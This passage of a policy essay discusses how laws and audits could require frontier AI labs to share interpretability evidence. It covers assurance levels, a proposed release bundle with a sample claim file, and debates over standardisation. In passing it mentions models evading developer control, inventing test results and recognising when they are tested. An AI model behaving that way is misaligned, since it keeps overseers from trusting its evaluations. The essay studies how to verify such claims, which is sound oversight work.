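The audits check companies against their own published safety frameworks, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. If a lab's framework doesn't mention interpretability, this part of the audit won't cover it. But the audit covers the whole section of the law, which also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and that includes the risk of a model evading its developer's control. If a lab cited internal evidence that its model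 was very unlikely to be misaligned, the auditor could arguably ask to see that evidence. This reading is untested, and the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

The law also bars an auditor from auditing a lab if either has a financial interest in the other. Anthropic therefore couldn't hire Goodfire as its auditor if it still holds the shares it bought in 2025.

The closest the law comes to requiring a shared format is making developers publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims". It doesn't specify the form, and a file containing only headline scores would probably comply.

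California's and New York's earlier laws require developers to assess and disclose risks. Cooley (2026) lists the usual duties under such laws, including transparency reports and incident reporting, and none involves access to model internals. Neither law requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

CIO Dive reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed two more bills, one on how third-party organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law and one creating a state registry of auditors. A California State Assembly analysis of the first bill, SB 813, describes a new commission that would write both minimum standards and advanced ones based on emerging best practices. If the final law kept that design, rules on interpretability evidence would fit naturally in the advanced standards.

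Congress could override much of this. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require third-party audits nationally and block new state requirements on the same subject, but MLex (2026) reported in September that the bill hadn't advanced.

None of the duties described above mentions dictionaries, transcoders or attribution graphs. The Code names the raw signals an evaluator might read, and Illinois gives auditors a broad right to see materials, but a lab can comply with both without saving its evidence in a format others can load.

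### How much assurance an audit provides

A rule could also specify how far readers should be able to rely on an audit's conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. It recommends AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible.

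They say auditors should get access to model internals in proportion to the level they aim for, so interpretability evidence could be used at every level. The last column below shows one way to use it.

| Level | What it involves | Possible interpretability evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of one system that relies heavily on information from the company | Inspect the lab's dictionary and graphs, and recompute some results |
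| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the whole company | Test the claim with the auditor's own prompts and detectors, and search the lab's records for results it left out |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | Also prove that the activations came from the right model |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that can rule out significant deception by the company | Repeat the tests whenever the model changes, with safeguards against forged activations |

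These levels are easy to confuse with Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator can do with a model. An auditor with full white-box access might still provide little more than AAL-1 assurance if the lab chose the snapshot, supplied the dictionary and ran the servers.

Even AAL-4 would only rule out deception by the company. An honest lab can still be wrong about its own model, for example because it relied on a feature that would disappear if it retrained the dictionary with a different random seed. A high assurance level therefore can't replace the controls and planted faults that show whether the method works.

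The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil rights nonprofit, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

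The same could easily happen with interpretability. If a law required every lab to publish a dictionary with a good reconstruction score, a lab could comply by releasing one for a single layer of an old model. Nobody would learn whether the claims in its latest system card were true.

Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote CDT's article, also argues that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe, and wants audits that can change what companies do (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). For interpretability evidence, one suitable consequence would be to bar labs from justifying a model's release with a claim that has failed an outside test.

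### What a release bundle would contain

To let outsiders check its evidence, a lab could prepare a bundle of files for each interpretability claim. It would publish some of the files and give the rest to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. Existing formats cover some of the bundle's contents.

| Item | What it should include | Do existing formats carry it? | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
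| Model identity | Hashes of the weights and serving code, and the snapshot's date | Mostly no. Dictionary and graph files usually give only a model name. Hugging Face records revisions of public files | Public |
| Dictionary or transcoder | Weights, hook points, activation function, thresholds, scaling, training data, random seed, and a test passage with the expected values | Mostly. SAELens covers the main settings, but labs rarely include a test passage | Auditor, for a closed model |
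| Quality scores | Active features per token, unexplained variance, prediction losses, stability across seeds, and the text used | Partly. Neuronpedia lists some scores | Public |
| Attribution graphs | Full and pruned graphs, the transcoders' hashes, and the generator's version and settings | Partly. Neuronpedia's schema makes the generator and pruning settings optional | Pruned graph public, full graph to the auditor |
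| Prompts | Every prompt behind the claim, and how the lab chose them | Partly. A graph file carries its own prompt | Public, except hazardous prompts and user data |
| Intervention results | Features changed, strengths, layers, and outputs before and after | No common format | Summary public, transcripts to the auditor |
| Controls | The same tests with random features, unrelated vectors and a simple probe | No | Public |
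| Failed attempts | Every other dictionary, feature, prompt set and steering strength the lab tried | No | Count public, details to the auditor |

The least standardised items are among the most important. A lab can already share a feature dictionary in a form that loads correctly, but has no standard way to report that steering with a random vector worked as well as steering with a feature from the dictionary.

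The bundle also needs a short file that links the claim to the evidence. For the claim about invented test results, it might look like this, with made-up field names and values:

```
{
  "claim": "The model represents its test results as invented",
  "used_to_justify_release": true,
  "model_hash": "9f2c...",
  "detector": {
    "type": "linear probe",
    "location": "residual stream, layer 40",
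    "hash": "41ab..."
  },
  "test_passage": {
    "file": "check.txt",
    "expected_score": 3.17,
    "tolerance": 0.02
  },
  "analyses_run": 20,
  "analyses_reported": 1
}
```

An auditor can use the test passage to confirm within minutes that the detector works as intended. Readers can see from the last two lines that the lab tried 20 analyses and reported one.

File size would not be a serious obstacle for a single claim. For a model with 16,384 numbers per token in its residual stream, a dictionary with about a million features would take up roughly 69 gigabytes. Saving failed attempts could require much more storage, but the lab could keep only the settings and results for most of them, not the weights.

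### Whether to require it now

The best argument for requiring these records soon is that they make selective evidence much easier to spot. Suppose a worthless analysis has a 5 percent chance of looking convincing by luck. If a lab tries $k$ such analyses independently, the chance that at least one looks convincing is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

For $k = 20$, that is 64 percent. Real analyses of one model overlap, so the true figure would usually be lower, but a reader who sees only the successful analysis can't make any correction. A lab could still leave failures out of its list, but an auditor could catch some omissions by comparing the list with the lab's computing logs, and the lab would know this in advance.

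Shared records would also save auditors time. If an evaluator with 20 business days spends five of them working out an undocumented scaling factor, that uses up a quarter of the audit, and the next evaluator may have to repeat the work. Shared records would make labs easier to compare, too. If two companies report how often their models internally recognise tests, the records would show whether they counted the same kinds of transcript.

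The usual objection is that the methods change too fast for a format to stay current, and the new tools on Neuronpedia in 2026 are an example of this. A fixed format could also favour one technique. If regulators accepted only sparse autoencoders, labs would keep producing them even where a simple probe worked better, and auditors would learn to check little else. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would like evaluation science, best practice and tools to advance "in parallel to longer-term standards".

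This is a good reason not to standardise the method, but regulators could still standardise the interface and the metadata. The interface would be a short list of operations, such as reading activations, changing them and taking gradients, with agreed names for the places in the model where they apply. The metadata would record which model and tool the lab used, with what settings, and how many analyses it ran. A natural language autoencoder and a dictionary are stored in very different files, but both have hashes, settings and a place in the model where they read.

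A lab might fill in every metadata field correctly and still supply a tool that nobody else can run. The rule should therefore include a practical test: an outsider with the bundle and the promised access must be able to reproduce the values for the test passage. The lab could use any file format that passes.

Such a standard would still need updating. A useful model is a New York State Senate bill that would have a state office review its rules for third-party verifiers every year and update them as the science changes.

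Secrecy is a more manageable problem. A dictionary and its labels reveal something about a closed model and its training, but the sensitive files can go to an auditor under confidentiality, and the public needs only the hashes, scores and controls. Illinois already lets developers keep auditors on site and restrict copying. For artifacts, these limits work only if the auditor can run the files on the lab's machines, since nobody can check 69 gigabytes of weights by reading them. An auditor could still take what they learned to a competitor later. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditors. The periods are meant to protect auditors' independence, but they would probably reduce this risk too.

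The hardest objection to answer is that labs may publish less. Anthropic voluntarily reported ten worrying patterns in its system card for Mythos 5.1. If every such finding required a bundle, the company might have reported fewer, or none. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* describes a similar incentive in New York's law, where holding developers to their own safety frameworks rewards frameworks that are easy to comply with over frameworks that reduce risk.

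The duty should depend on how a lab uses a claim. The EU's Code already requires labs to justify in detail why a model's risks are acceptable. A bundle could be compulsory for any interpretability evidence in that justification and optional for everything else, including research papers and admissions of faults. Anthropic could then publish its ten patterns without a bundle, but would need one if it used the same autoencoder to argue that a model was safe.

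A lab might respond by relying only on behavioural tests in its justification. Regulators could discourage this by requiring equally good records for behavioural evidence, so that dropping interpretability would save little work. The Code partly does this already by requiring developers to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Illinois adds another incentive, because a lab accused of making a misleading statement about risk could use a complete bundle to show that it had acted reasonably and in good faith.

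On balance, the case for requiring the metadata and the practical test now is strong, at least for claims that a lab uses to justify a release. A compulsory file format is hard to justify, because a format that suits this year's tools could hinder work by next year. The six companies in the White House Accord could voluntarily include the metadata in the minimum standards they owe by 31 January 2027. The EU's AI Office could do more by publishing a page of guidance on when access to activations is "appropriate", which evaluators could cite when a developer refuses.

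Someone also has to choose the auditors and keep the records. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* points out that AI safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select, and proposes a clearinghouse to provide accreditation, funding and independence. The clearinghouse could also store each bundle's hashes from the day a lab makes its claim, so the lab couldn't replace a file undetected after an auditor asked to see it.
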